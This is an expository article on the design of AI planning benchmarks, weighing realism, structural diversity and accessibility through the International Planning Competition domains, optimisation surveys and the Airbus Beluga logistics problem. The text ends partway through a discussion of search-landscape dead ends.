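# Realism, structural diversity and accessibility in the design of AI benchmark suites

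## What a benchmark suite is for, and where the three goals come from

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of test problems, with rules for running AI systems on them and scoring the results. Many branches of AI have one. Automated planning, the branch in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, has an unusually full record of how people built its suites and what they gave up.

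The most basic use of a suite is to test whether a new method beats the old ones. If the problems stay the same from year to year, the scores also show progress. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, which dates from 2002, Howe and Dahlman (2011) observed that tests on shared problems had highlighted dramatic growth in the size of the problems that planning programs could solve. They also repeated an older warning that benchmarks steer research, because researchers will build systems that excel on them whether or not the benchmarks resemble any application that people care about.

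Benchmark suites also matter outside research. *Democratizing usage of planning systems by facilitating research in algorithm selection*, from IBM Research, describes an impatient user who tries one planning program at random, sees it do badly and gives up on general-purpose planning programs. Published scores might keep such a user from giving up, if the test problems are enough like the user's own. A regulator who uses scores to judge what a system can do likewise needs test problems that resemble the ones the system will face in use.

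### Planning problems and how to write them down

A simple planning problem involves a van, a parcel, a depot and a shop. Five facts, each true or false, describe any situation: the van is at the depot, the van is at the shop, the parcel is at the depot, the parcel is at the shop, and the parcel is in the van. In the initial state, the van is at the shop and the parcel is at the depot. The goal is to have the parcel at the shop. The actions are driving, loading and unloading. Each has a precondition, which states when the action is possible, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Loading at the depot requires both the van and the parcel to be there; afterwards "the parcel is in the van" is true and "the parcel is at the depot" is false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. One plan here is to drive to the depot,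 load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload it.

A planner is a program that finds such plans by itself. The planners discussed here are general-purpose, so all their information about vans comes from the problem description. A four-step plan is easy to find, but the number of possible situations grows quickly as parcels are added. With one parcel there are six (two places for the van, three for the parcel). With twenty there are 2 × 3²⁰, or nearly seven billion, which is too many for a planner to examine them all. A person can still solve this problem easily by seeing that all twenty parcels can go in one trip, but other problems have no such shortcut. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011) point out in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* that planning is computationally hard even in its simplest forms, so no planner can be fast on every problem, and the choice of test problems matters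 a great deal.

The general rules about vans, parcels and loading make up a domain. A particular list of vans, parcels and places, with starting positions and a goal, is an instance of that domain. The standard language for both is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott released in 1998. It describes the domain and the instance separately, so one domain can have any number of instances. McDermott's maxim was "physics, not advice", meaning that a PDDL description should set out how the world works and give the planner no hints about how to search. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, credit the language with much of the field's progress, because researchers can easily compare systems that share it. Before PDDL, somebody had to translate each problem by hand for each planner.

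STRIPS is the simplest and most common subset of PDDL. It is named after a 1971 planner, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. A STRIPS precondition can only list facts that must all be true, and an effect can only make a fact true or false. The parcel example fits within these restrictions.

ADL, a richer subset, allows "not", "or", "for all" and "there exists" in preconditions and goals. It also allows conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition holds when the action is taken. For example, "the van may enter the depot only if no other van is there" is a single precondition in ADL, but STRIPS has no way to express "no other" directly.

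Real delivery firms also care about fuel, money and time. Maria Fox and Derek Long therefore extended the language to PDDL2.1 for the 2002 planning competition, adding numbers and actions that take time. In *Imperfect Match*, Boddy (2011) objected that the extension only partly met the aim of expressing more realistic planning problems, because it deliberately stayed close to the classical models and solution methods. Fox and Long limited the extension because nobody would enter the competition if planners could not use the language.

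### The International Planning Competition

The International Planning Competition (IPC) began in 1998 and has run every few years since. Research groups submit planners, and the organisers run them all on the same problems and publish the results. Five planners took part in 1998, 16 in 2000, 14 in 2002 and 19 in the main part of the 2004 event. By 2023 there were five tracks. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 entries from 23 teams in the oldest track alone, though many were variants of one another.

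The problems from the first planning competition became the field's standard tests partly because they were readily available. Anyone could download 28 domains, seven from the competition itself and 21 that the organisers had considered, all written in a language that a growing number of planners could read. Authors testing a new planner no longer had to invent problems or defend their choice.

Hoffmann and Edelkamp (2011), in *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4*, argue that a competition is far better at assessing the state of the art than experiments by individual authors, because it compares more systems and because the organisers choose the problems. This is a fair point, though entrants can have some influence over that choice. In its 2026 track for problems with numbers, the International Planning Competition kept the domains hidden from entrants until the evaluation, so that nobody could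 tune a planner to them. But its *Preliminary Schedule and Call for Domains* also invited entrants to propose domains. The organisers acknowledged that a team whose domain they picked would have some advantage on it, but regarded this as a good incentive to submit high-quality proposals.

Planning researchers quickly came to rely on benchmarks. Howe and Dahlman reviewed the 44 papers at the field's main conference in 2000 and found 12 on improvements to classical planning, the basic kind in the van example. All 12 relied heavily on benchmark comparisons. Six used the 1998 competition problems and six used another ready-made collection. The range of domains was also narrow, with a delivery domain called Logistics appearing in 11 of the 12 papers.

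The pattern holds a quarter of a century later. *Dynamic Tree Databases in Automated Planning* (2025) tests its method on 6,495 classical planning tasks, of which 3,758 (58%) come from IPC events between 1998 and 2023. In their university lecture *Planning Systems and the IPC*, Torralba and Croitoru tell students that the work of implementing planners efficiently "was and is mostly done by people hoping to win an IPC award". If they are right, whoever picks the competition's problems strongly influences what planners become good at.

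### The toy complaint and the 2004 competition

For many years the best-known planning problem involved three toy blocks. It comes from Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. In this problem, called Sussman's anomaly, block C starts on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that handles the two parts of the goal one after the other gets stuck. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is left under both other blocks. Howe and Dahlman recall that every planner had to "cut its teeth" on Blocksworld. In an appendix, *Benchmark Problems*, they describe toy problems as well-known synthetic problems that test some attribute of planners, and report that these made up most of planning's test sets.

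Critics found this embarrassing and complained of the field's "obsession with toy examples". The complaint is somewhat weaker than it sounds. *Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001) called the disparagement of toy domains fashionable and less than healthy. It argued that a toy domain supports systematic experiments when researchers understand it properly, and that much of the bad reputation came from researchers who had not. Howe and Dahlman, citing this work, note that the best-known Blocksworld instances are atypical because they need only short plans and the best plan is easy to find. This is a reason to study toy domains more carefully, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a planner could run an airport.

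Jörg Hoffmann and Stefan Edelkamp, who organised the main part of the fourth competition (IPC-4) in 2004, took the critics' side in practice. They held a workshop a year ahead, where planner developers and other researchers could argue about the choice of problems among other things, and then made application-oriented benchmarks their main effort. With Sylvie Thiébaux, the co-author of the defence of Blocksworld, and three others, they built domains from five applications:

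- airport ground traffic control
- the transport of oil products through pipelines
- the checking of communication protocols for deadlock
- the restoration of power supply after a fault
- the setting up of calls on mobile devices

*Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, the group's account of that work, starts from two intuitions that Hoffmann and colleagues considered widely accepted. A benchmark should reflect an application of the technology, and a set of benchmarks should cover different kinds of structure instead of restating similar tasks. Past competitions had done poorly on both counts. Five of the seven domains in 1998 were variants of transportation, as were three of the six in 2002, so a planner that was especially good at transportation problems would have looked better overall than it was.

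The third goal, accessibility, came from the organisers' need for entrants. In 2004, 11 of the 19 planners could handle only STRIPS or slight extensions of it, so a suite in a richer language would have excluded them.

By the end of the paper, the three goals are realism, structural diversity and accessibility. Realism is how closely a benchmark's constraints, instances, aims and scoring match those of an application. Structural diversity is how much the problems differ in the properties that determine which methods solve them. Accessibility is how easily other people's systems can take in the benchmark, run on it and receive a score. Hoffmann and colleagues say explicitly that the goals conflict.

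They also required, though it is not on their list, that the problems be neither too easy nor too hard. If every planner solves an instance in a second, or none solves it within the time limit, the instance doesn't show which planner is better. The International Planning Competition's page on *The 2004 Competition* refers to "problems at the edge of current capabilities". The usual way to find that edge is to make a series of instances of growing size and see where each planner starts to fail, which is why anyone proposing a domain in response to the 2026 call is asked to consider how easily its difficulty scales.

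The limit of what planners can solve varies with the type of planner. Some must find the best possible plan, while others, called "satisficing" planners, need only find one that works. In the mobile-call domain of 2004, satisficing planners needed almost no time, while a planner that had to prove its schedule optimal could search for a long time. Hoffmann and Edelkamp judged that the two kinds were in effect solving different problems and gave them separate tracks for the first time.

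A realistic problem also isn't necessarily at the difficulty where some planners succeed and others fail. The 2023 competition included a domain about fitting quantum circuits onto real hardware, which won the prize for best domain submission. In the track for optimal planners, the ten best entries solved either 13 or 14 of its tasks, so it hardly separated them. On Labyrinth, a domain from a board game, the same ten solved between one and eight tasks. This is one track in one year, but it shows that a toy problem can be more useful for comparing planners than a serious application.

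Hoffmann and colleagues admit that there is no widely accepted mathematical definition of a useful benchmark set, and that judging one is mostly a matter of intuitions "and, worse, personal opinions". Their example is the Movie domain from 1998. Its instances can be arbitrarily large, but they all have the same set of reachable situations; only the number of actions with the same effect increases. Movie is arguably useful despite this apparent defect, because it shows which planners have trouble with that feature. The group therefore did not formally claim that its suite was better than earlier ones, and said only that it had tried to make the problems as realistic, diverse and accessible as it could.

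Later organisers have not settled the matter. The call for the *Workshop on the International Planning Competition (WIPC 2024)* at ICAPS, the field's main conference, still listed as an open topic whether the competition's benchmarks are a good standard for evaluating planners. The 2026 call describes a link to real applications as desirable but not necessary, a much more modest aim than that of 2004.

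Language-model agents are programs in which a text-generating model chooses and carries out actions, and designers of tests for them face the same three demands. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) combines three classic domains that pose different difficulties with two modelled on applied settings, and stores all five as data files so that others can add more without changing the code. The old complaint also recurs in *REALM-Bench* (2025), which objects that existing planning benchmarks have simpler dependencies between tasks, resources and times than real problems do.

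## Realism: what survives when an application becomes a benchmark

A benchmark can be realistic in some respects and invented in others. Suppose someone turns a delivery firm's work into test problems for planners. The domain has a real origin if the firm exists and faces this task. The constraints may include the firm's rules on load limits and drivers' hours, or omit them. The instances may come from last month's orders or from a random generator. The objective may be to minimise the firm's costs, or only the number of steps in the plan. The problems may allow for uncertainty, such as traffic jams and customers who are out, or assume that every action works. A designer can get any one of these right and the others wrong, so calling a benchmark "realistic" without saying in which respects is not very informative.

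Realism is also different from difficulty. Hoffmann and colleagues mention Rubik's Cube and the box-pushing game Sokoban as domains that would have been very hard for the planners of 2004 but were completely unrealistic. Airport traffic is realistic, but planners can usually solve it because a few planes have ample space on a real airport, even though one can devise airports where the shortest solution is enormously long.

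A realistic-sounding story is not enough either. The Elevator domain of the 2000 competition came from an actual lift-control application, in which passengers get in and out by themselves when the lift stops. In the STRIPS version, the planner decided whether each passenger got in or out, and could leave somebody standing at an open door if that suited the plan. The problem descriptions still mentioned passengers, floors and a lift, but general-purpose planners of this kind use only the rules and the numbers, and would search in the same way if the passengers were called crates.

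### Starting from an application or from a story

Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish two ways of designing a domain. In bottom-up design, the designer invents a domain, such as the van and parcel problem, with some real scenario loosely in mind. In top-down design, the designer takes an actual or possible application and simplifies it until planners can attempt it. Bottom-up design was the tradition, and by the group's count, the competitions before 2004 had only three top-down domains: Elevator, Satellite and Rovers, the last two about gathering data in space.

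Top-down design, which starts from a real application, can require such heavy simplification that little of the application is left. The group concedes that it could just as well have invented its oil pipeline domain from scratch. It still defends starting from the application, because a domain derived this way is more likely to keep some structure that matters in practice. Designers can also compare the domain with the application to see what is missing, and therefore how to make the next version more realistic.

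The argument about structure is plausible but untested. Testing it would require running the same planners on the full applications, which the planners of 2004 could not handle.

There is better evidence that an application helps designers improve a domain. In the 2002 version of Satellite, satellites could send their images to Earth at any time. Derek Long, one of the domain's creators, considered this its main shortcoming, since a satellite is in view of an antenna only during certain periods. The 2004 organisers therefore added time windows for sending data. They later learned that time windows for taking the images mattered at least as much, because the Earth's rotation or another object often hides the target. Designers could not correct an invented domain in this way, because they would have nothing to check it against.

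Satellite also shows how much realism depends on inside knowledge of the application. The organisers placed the new windows so that plans a planner had produced in 2002 would still work. They admitted that the result was rather arbitrary and might be far from real satellite operations. For four of their five new applications, by contrast, they had a collaborator who had worked on the application for years.

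### Five applications and what the organisers removed

All five domains belong to the deterministic part of the 2004 competition, so the planner knows the full initial situation and every action has its intended effect. The other simplifications differ a good deal between domains.

#### Airport

Ground controllers tell each plane which way to taxi and when to stop, so that departing planes reach a runway and arriving planes reach a parking position. Planes must not collide or enter the area behind a large plane whose engines are running. The goal is to minimise the total time planes spend taxiing.

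The benchmark keeps the safety rules in some detail. A tug must push a plane back from its gate before the plane can start its engines, and the area the plane then blocks depends on whether it is light, medium or heavy. The designers simplified space by cutting the runways and taxiways into segments and allowing only one plane in each, although several real planes can stand in the same stretch of taxiway. They thought this did little harm because heavy conflicting traffic occurs only near the parking positions, which makes it fairly easy to choose segments of different lengths that are precise enough without being too numerous.

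The change to the objective was more serious. Planners had to minimise the makespan, which is the time at which the last plane arrives, instead of the total taxiing time. Suppose three planes set off together and arrive after 3, 4 and 10 minutes under one plan, or after 9, 10 and 10 minutes under another. Both plans have a makespan of 10 minutes, but the total taxiing time is 17 minutes under the first and 29 under the second, a difference that would certainly matter to an airport.

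The organisers did not want this change. To add up the taxiing times, a planner has to know how long each plane has waited, and the PDDL of 2004 had no good way to express that. An explicit waiting action would have required planners to choose among infinitely many waiting times. The competition's committee rejected a new language construct that would have let each plane record its arrival time, partly because no other domain seemed to need it. In any case, only one of the 19 planners could work towards an objective other than the built-in ones.

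The instances are the best thing about the domain. Wolfgang Hatzack, who had written his doctoral thesis on this application, supplied Astras, a simulator he had based on real airports, originally for training controllers. Sebastian Trüg extended it to save the traffic at any moment as a PDDL problem. Frankfurt and Zurich proved too large for the competition, but Munich was manageable. Of the 50 instances, 15 use the whole of Munich airport, 15 use half of it and 20 use three much smaller airports. The largest has 15 planes moving around Munich, with ten more about to land in some versions, which Hoffmann and colleagues regard as a realistic amount of traffic there. However, the traffic is simulated rather than recorded, and each instance is a single snapshot, while a real controller has to replan continually as new planes appear and old plans fall behind schedule.

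The benchmark gives planners more freedom to choose routes than controllers have. Real airports usually prescribe standard routes because controllers, with little help from computers, could not otherwise manage the traffic. The designers prescribed routes only in some areas, mainly near the runways of large airports, so that planners could make some use of their greater capacity. The designers consider Airport realistic except for its objective.

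#### Pipesworld

Oil companies send different products through the same pipe, one behind another. The pipe is always full, so pumping liquid in at one end pushes the same volume out at the other, and what comes out may be a different product. The operator has to deliver certain amounts of product to certain places, sometimes by a deadline. Some products must not touch inside a pipe because they would spoil each other, and the tanks at each place have limited capacity.

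A real operator can pump any amount of liquid, but in the benchmark all liquid comes in equal, indivisible batches. Smaller batches would be more accurate, but there would be more of them, which would make the problem description larger. This trade-off is much worse than the one at the airport because any batch may pass through any pipe, so the designers couldn't use small batches in one part of the network and large ones in another.

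The goals are artificial too, because they name the particular batches that must arrive. A customer who orders three batches of diesel doesn't care which three arrive, but a goal written that way would have to list every possible combination. With ten batches of diesel in the network, there are 120. The designers also left out one-way pipes, as well as refineries and customers that add or remove products at known times.

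In the benchmark, the objects still affect each other in an odd way. Moving one batch moves everything else in the same pipe, which reminded Hoffmann and colleagues more of Rubik's Cube than of ordinary transport. In one of their examples, the shortest way to bring a single batch to its destination takes eight pumping operations and sends liquid around two loops. They say such loops can also be necessary in real pipelines, though probably not often.

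The instances are random and use five invented networks, the largest of which is much smaller than the real network shown for comparison. To set the deadlines, the designers ran their own planner, Mips, on each problem without deadlines, then chose a random point between each batch's arrival in Mips's plan and the end of that plan. This guaranteed that a solution existed, but a real customer's deadline doesn't depend on a planner's output. The designers also had to discard every instance that Mips couldn't solve, so the deadline problems were all within reach of at least one planner of the time.

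Hoffmann and colleagues think that Pipesworld keeps some of the application's core difficulties but is closer to a complicated toy than to software that could control a pipeline. They doubt that planners will ever solve a realistic version unless PDDL gains a special data structure for the contents of a pipe.

#### Power supply restoration (PSR)

When a fault occurs on a power line, the circuit breaker at the source feeding it opens, which also cuts power to all the healthy lines on that source. The task is to restore power to those lines by opening and closing switches. A typical plan is to open the switches around the faulty line to isolate it, close another switch to supply some of the healthy lines from a neighbouring source, and then close the breaker again to supply the rest.

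In practice the sensors and switches are unreliable, so the operators may not know where the fault is or which switches are open. Sometimes they must decide whether to operate a switch just to find out more. They also have to respect the capacity of lines and sources and limit the costs of the breakdown. The benchmark leaves all of this out. It gives the planner the exact state of a network that can carry any load.

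The benchmark also removed the choice of which lines to restore. A real operator tries to resupply as many healthy lines as possible. In the benchmark, a separate program worked out in advance which lines could be supplied and listed them all in the goal. The designers had considered asking planners to supply every line that can be supplied, but couldn't express that goal compactly in STRIPS.

Contracts prevented the group from using real data, so its instances came from a random generator whose default settings represent real networks. The designers departed from those defaults by allowing deeper networks and varying the fault rate, to obtain problems of increasing difficulty. They remark that the lowest fault rates are more realistic and that medium ones give harder problems on average. The largest instances have up to 100 power sources, which matches or exceeds the number in a typical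 real network. The pure STRIPS instances have at most six, because larger ones became unmanageable when the designers rewrote them in that language.

The benchmark does preserve one unusual feature of the application. Even in a large network, changing a few switches may be enough, and the difficulty is finding which ones. Hoffmann and colleagues still conclude that removing the uncertainty and the costs made the domain unsuitable for practical use.

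#### Promela

Promela is a language for describing processes that run at the same time and send each other messages. Engineers give these descriptions to a program called SPIN, which looks for errors in designs such as operating systems, communication protocols and railway signalling. One common error is deadlock, in which every process is waiting and none can continue. Looking for a deadlock is very similar to planning, with the deadlock as the goal and the steps that lead to it as the plan.

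Stefan Edelkamp wrote a program that translates Promela into PDDL, so this domain has an unusually direct link to its application. But the translator handled only part of the language and did not support, for example, processes that start other processes. The competition problems covered only deadlock errors.

The problems came from two textbook examples. In Dining Philosophers, people sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each person needs two forks to eat. If everybody picks up the left fork, they all wait forever for the right one. Optical Telegraph has a similar deadlock between pairs of communicating stations, after a much longer exchange of signals. In both, instances differ only in the number of philosophers or stations.

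Hoffmann and colleagues comment that toy examples from this field are no better than planning's own. They note that it would have been easy to write Dining Philosophers bottom-up, with actions such as eating and thinking. They instead worked top-down from the Promela version, but the result was still a problem about philosophers and forks, so top-down design doesn't guarantee realistic instances.

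#### UMTS call setup

In UMTS, a standard for third-generation mobile phones, starting an application such as a video call takes eight steps, from checking the phone's memory and display to reserving radio capacity. If the user starts several applications, their steps compete for the same resources. The aim is to have everything running as soon as possible, so makespan is the right objective here, although it was the wrong one for Airport.

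The designers modelled 15 resources, while real networks use several hundred parameters. Each step has a fixed duration, regardless of network traffic. The durations are plausible figures, not measurements from applications on a real device. Each instance has up to ten applications, and the designers made more instances by slightly changing the time windows.

Three of the domain's six versions also contain a useless action. It seems to achieve in one step what normally takes several, but it destroys another fact that the plan needs and cannot restore. The designers added it to see how it would affect planners. This made the domain less realistic, but a suite also has to show where planners go wrong.

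Hoffmann and colleagues consider UMTS relatively realistic apart from the missing resources, most of which they regard as less important.

#### Comparing the five

The table sets out how the domains differ in their constraints, instances and objectives.

| Domain | Constraints | Instances | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Safety rules kept; space cut into segments | Simulated traffic, 30 of 50 on all or half of Munich airport | Last arrival instead of total taxiing time |
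| Pipesworld | Liquid cut into equal batches; tank limits and deadlines only in some versions | Random, on invented networks | Deliver named batches instead of amounts |
| PSR | Switching kept; capacity limits dropped | Random; contracts ruled out real data | Supply listed lines; costs dropped |
| Promela | Part of the language, translated automatically | Two textbook examples | Find a deadlock |
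| UMTS | 15 resources, against several hundred real parameters | Plausible timings | Fastest setup, as in reality |

No domain is best in every column. Airport has the most realistic instances but the wrong objective, while UMTS has the right objective but only estimated timings. Counting the simplifications would not help much, because the same simplification can be mild in one domain and severe in another. Dividing space into units hardly changes the problem of taxiing planes, but dividing oil into units changes the pipeline problem a great deal. PSR probably lost more realism than the other four domains when the designers assumed perfect information, because finding out what has happened is a large part of restoring power.

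### What real optimisation problems are like

Hoffmann and colleagues could compare each domain with the application behind it, but five applications are too few to show much about applications in general. Researchers in optimisation have tried to learn more by asking people who work on real applications. An optimisation program looks for the values of variables, such as the dimensions of a car part, that minimise or maximise a quantity such as weight. Optimisation algorithms are usually tested on artificial mathematical functions, but they can perform differently on real problems.

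*Towards Realistic Optimization Benchmarks* (van der Blom, Deist and colleagues, 2020) first reported results from an online questionnaire, based on 21 responses. Most of the problems had constraints and continuous variables, and testing one candidate solution often took hours of computing. The fuller study, *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire* (van der Blom, Deist and colleagues, 2020), covers 45 verified responses from October 2019 to July 2020. Of these problems, 25 came from engineering and the rest from fields such as logistics, chemistry and bioinformatics.

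The problems differed most clearly from the usual tests in their constraints. Thirty-four of the 45 problems had constraints beyond simple limits on each variable, and one had 45,000. In 15 of these, the program cannot always calculate the objective for a solution that breaks a constraint. For example, a simulation might not run on an impossible design. The algorithm then gets no information about how good that solution was. Van der Blom and colleagues note that the most popular benchmarks rarely include this situation.

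Problem size and computing time also matter. Seventeen problems had at least 100 variables, which is rare in benchmarks. In 18% of the problems, calculating the objective for a single candidate took an hour or more. Many respondents could run no more than 1,000 such calculations, though many others had no limit. An algorithm that does well after a million quick trials may be no use to someone who can run only a few hundred.

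Contrary to a common assumption, most of the objectives in the responses were deterministic, meaning that the same solution always gets the same value. Of the 45 problems, 32 did not change over time, and this information was missing for another seven. A benchmark without uncertainty can therefore be realistic, but this depends on the application. For power restoration, leaving uncertainty out was a serious omission.

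Many respondents did not know important properties of their own problems, such as whether the objective was convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). An artificial function built from only the known properties may therefore be too simple to be a realistic benchmark. Using the real problem avoids this, but its best solution is rarely known, so nobody can measure how close an algorithm has come to it. Van der Blom and colleagues see a use for both kinds of test.

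Applications appear more accessible in the questionnaire than in the 2004 organisers' account. Hoffmann and colleagues complained that few planning applications were public and that developers did not always agree to share theirs. Of the questionnaire's 45 problems, 37 had a published definition and 27 had published results. But a published definition is not enough for a usable test, and van der Blom and colleagues point out that the simulation software behind a problem may run only on particular platforms.

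The researchers acknowledge that these 45 problems are not a representative sample. They recruited many of the respondents through personal contacts, mostly among specialists in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeated variation and selection. That community is especially interested in problems with several conflicting objectives, so it is not surprising that 32 of the 45 had more than one. The study can't show how common any property is in industry, but it does show that some real problems have properties that popular suites neglect, and designers can use those findings to decide what to add.

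### The Airbus Beluga problem

Two of the 2004 group, Jörg Hoffmann and Sylvie Thiébaux, have more recently worked on an application that became both a public benchmark and a tool for its users. Airbus makes aircraft parts at several sites and flies many of them to assembly plants in large cargo planes called Belugas. *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations*, by Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues, describes how workers unload the parts, which rest on frames called jigs, and store them on racks until the factory needs them. The empty jigs go back to the racks and leave on a later flight.

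The racks make planning difficult because each holds a row of jigs, and workers can take out only the jig at either end. If the factory needs a wing from the middle of the row, they must first move another jig to a different rack, which takes 30 minutes. Such swaps become more likely as the racks fill, and eventually the whole system can block. When the flights or the production schedule change, experienced engineers make a new plan by hand, which takes up to two hours. A blockage could stop production and cost millions of euros in delay penalties.

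The planning version keeps many of these physical rules. *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Belugas arrive in a fixed order and that workers must unload the jigs from each one in a fixed order too. The racks have limited capacity, and the trailers on the Beluga side cannot move to the factory side. The goals are also more natural than those in Pipesworld. They specify how many empty jigs of each type must leave on the return flights, and the planner can choose which ones.

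Some of the engineers' preferences are harder to put into the model. Gaggl (2025) listed several in *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces*, a talk on the same work. The engineers like to keep one rack empty in case a flight changes or a rack needs maintenance, to put small jigs on small racks, and to keep empty jigs near the Beluga side and full ones near the factory. Gaggl argued that representing all the constraints in the planning model was not feasible. The group's solution is PlanPilot, a program in which an engineer can add the missing constraints by requiring or forbidding particular actions, and see how many plans are left.

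Eifler and colleagues also simplified the problem by planning for one flight at a time. Even instances with fewer than ten jigs and five racks are hard to solve in practice, so their tool divides a schedule of several flights into one problem per flight and solves them in order. A plan that suits one flight may therefore leave the racks badly arranged for the next. Engineers can require a certain number of racks to be free at the end of a plan, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

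The treatment of the objective is closer to how the engineers work. They preferred limits, such as "fewer than two swaps", to a single combined score. If no plan meets all their limits, the tool looks for a small set of requirements that cannot all be met together and explains the conflict. For instance, it might show that fewer than two swaps is impossible while one rack stays empty and one trailer is under maintenance. The engineer can then decide which requirement to relax.

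This project, too, left out uncertainty, although flights and production schedules do change. It had studied probabilistic methods, which account for how likely different events are, but Eifler and colleagues left them out of the tool because the methods could not yet handle problems as large as those real users faced. Including them would also have required a good deal of extra engineering to let users simulate disruptions and see the results.

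The public competition on the same application did include uncertainty, but in a separate track. DMANET's *The Airbus Beluga Competition is open!* (2024) announced one track for fixed conditions, one for random events and one for explaining plans. A team from the company Hiverge won the first two tracks, according to AIODP's *Recognizing Excellence in the Beluga™ AI Challenge* (2026). Its method used large language models to write programs specifically for the Beluga problem. This is encouraging, but the competition did not show whether such a method would suit the tool, from which engineers also want to learn why a plan is impossible and what they could change.

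In May 2025, Airbus engineers who plan the rack system tried the software on representative samples of real operational data at the company's site in Finkenwerder, Hamburg. Eifler and colleagues report that the engineers valued the advice when time was short, and that the tool reduced their stress while leaving them in full control of the final plan. None of the 2004 domains had a test of this kind, in which the people who do the real job judge whether the simplified problem is still useful to them. This evidence is modest because the researchers published no figures on time saved or on how the tool's plans compared with the engineers' own. They plan to make the problem more representative and to add uncertain production demands.

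## Structural diversity: what makes two problems different in kind

Two problems differ in structure if a method that does well on one does badly on the other. This has little to do with what the problems are about. One of the five transportation domains in the 1998 competition, Mystery, didn't look like a transportation problem because, as Howe and Dahlman recall, its objects and actions had meaningless names.

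Delivery problems can also differ in structure. In Logistics, a vehicle that has gone to the wrong place can always drive back, so a planner can recover from any mistake. In Mystery, journeys use up fuel, and a wasted trip may leave a parcel stranded for good. A planner that always takes the most promising next step is much safer in Logistics than in Mystery.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that planners had become so fast partly because most of the usual benchmarks had similar structures. The benchmarks had also influenced how planners were designed. In *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert (2006) pointed out that developers had invented some techniques to overcome weaknesses on particular domains, such as Blocksworld. In one track of the 2004 competition, three of the five best planners were variations on a single program, FF.

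The 2004 organisers had no general definition of structure to check their suite against. They used several partial measures, including computational complexity, the shape of the search landscape, and the number of actions that add or need each fact.

### Computational complexity

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. A problem is polynomial if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always finds one. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The shortest solutions to PSPACE-complete planning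 problems can be exponentially long.

Helmert classified each domain by how hard it is to decide whether an instance has any plan, and separately by how hard it is to decide whether it has a plan with at most a given number of actions. In Satellite, a planner can easily find some plan by photographing one target after another, but finding the shortest plan is much harder.

| Domain in 2004 | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan this short? |
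|---|---|---|
| PSR (power supply restoration) | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Dining Philosophers | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Satellite | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Pipesworld | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Airport | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

By this measure, the 2004 suite was more varied than its predecessors. In every 2002 domain, deciding whether a short plan exists is NP-complete, and in all but one, deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial time. No earlier competition had a PSPACE-complete domain.

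Helmert proved the result for Airport by showing that planes on taxiways can reproduce a puzzle called Sliding Tokens, in which tokens move along the lines of a network from point to point and no two may be on neighbouring points. Some of these puzzles need exponentially many moves. If each token becomes a plane and each point a taxiway segment, and planes may not occupy neighbouring segments, each solution to one problem gives a solution to the other. But the proof relies on airports far more crowded than real ones.

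PSR is the opposite case. A polynomial method finds the shortest plan by opening every switch that connects a healthy line to a faulty one, then closing the smallest set of devices that reconnects the healthy lines. But this method is far from obvious, and general-purpose planners don't have it built in. PSR tended to be harder for them than Airport, even though the PSR instances in pure STRIPS were very small. A complexity class describes the worst instances a domain allows, so it may not predict how hard the instances in a suite are for a given planner.

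### The search landscape

Many planners choose where to search by estimating how far each situation is from the goal. They often get the estimate by solving an easier problem in which actions never make any fact false. A plan for this easier problem is called a relaxed plan, and h+ is the length of the shortest one.

In the earlier van example, the real plan has four steps, starting with a drive from the shop to the depot. In the relaxed problem, driving to the depot does not make "the van is at the shop" false, so the van is in both places at once. Three steps are then enough: drive to the depot, load the parcel and unload it at the shop. So h+ is 3, one less than the true distance. Calculating h+ exactly is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. FF, for example, quickly finds a relaxed plan that may not be the shortest.

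The values of h+ form a landscape in which each situation has a height and the goal is at height zero. Along the real plan for the van, the heights are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The drive to the depot is necessary but doesn't lead downhill. Several features of such landscapes affect how easily a planner can find its way to the goal:

- A dead end is a situation that the planner can reach but from which it cannot reach the goal. It is "unrecognised" if a relaxed plan still exists, because h+ then gives no warning.
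- The exit distance of a situation is the number of actions needed to get to a situation of the same height from which one more action leads downhill. It is 1 at the start of the van problem.
- A situation lies in a local minimum if every route to such an exit first goes uphill. If some route doesn't, the situation lies on a "bench", as the van's starting position does.

When FF is stuck, it examines all situations one action away, then two actions away, and so on until it finds one with a lower heuristic value. The number of situations grows exponentially with the distance searched. But if exit distances stay below a fixed limit regardless of instance size, the total work remains polynomial.

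Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, proved which of these features occur in 30 common benchmark domains. Twenty-four have no unrecognised dead ends, and 13 have no local minima. In 12, FF's search would always take polynomial time if it had the exact value of h+. This is good evidence that the usual benchmarks suited planners like FF. Hoffmann invented FF's search method before discovering that so many benchmarks favoured it.

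Airport is one of the domains with unrecognised dead ends. Suppose a taxiway has four segments in a row and no side exits. Plane A is in segment 1 and must reach segment 4, while plane B is in segment 4 and must reach segment 1. Only one plane may be in a segment at a time, so they can never pass each other and there is no real plan.

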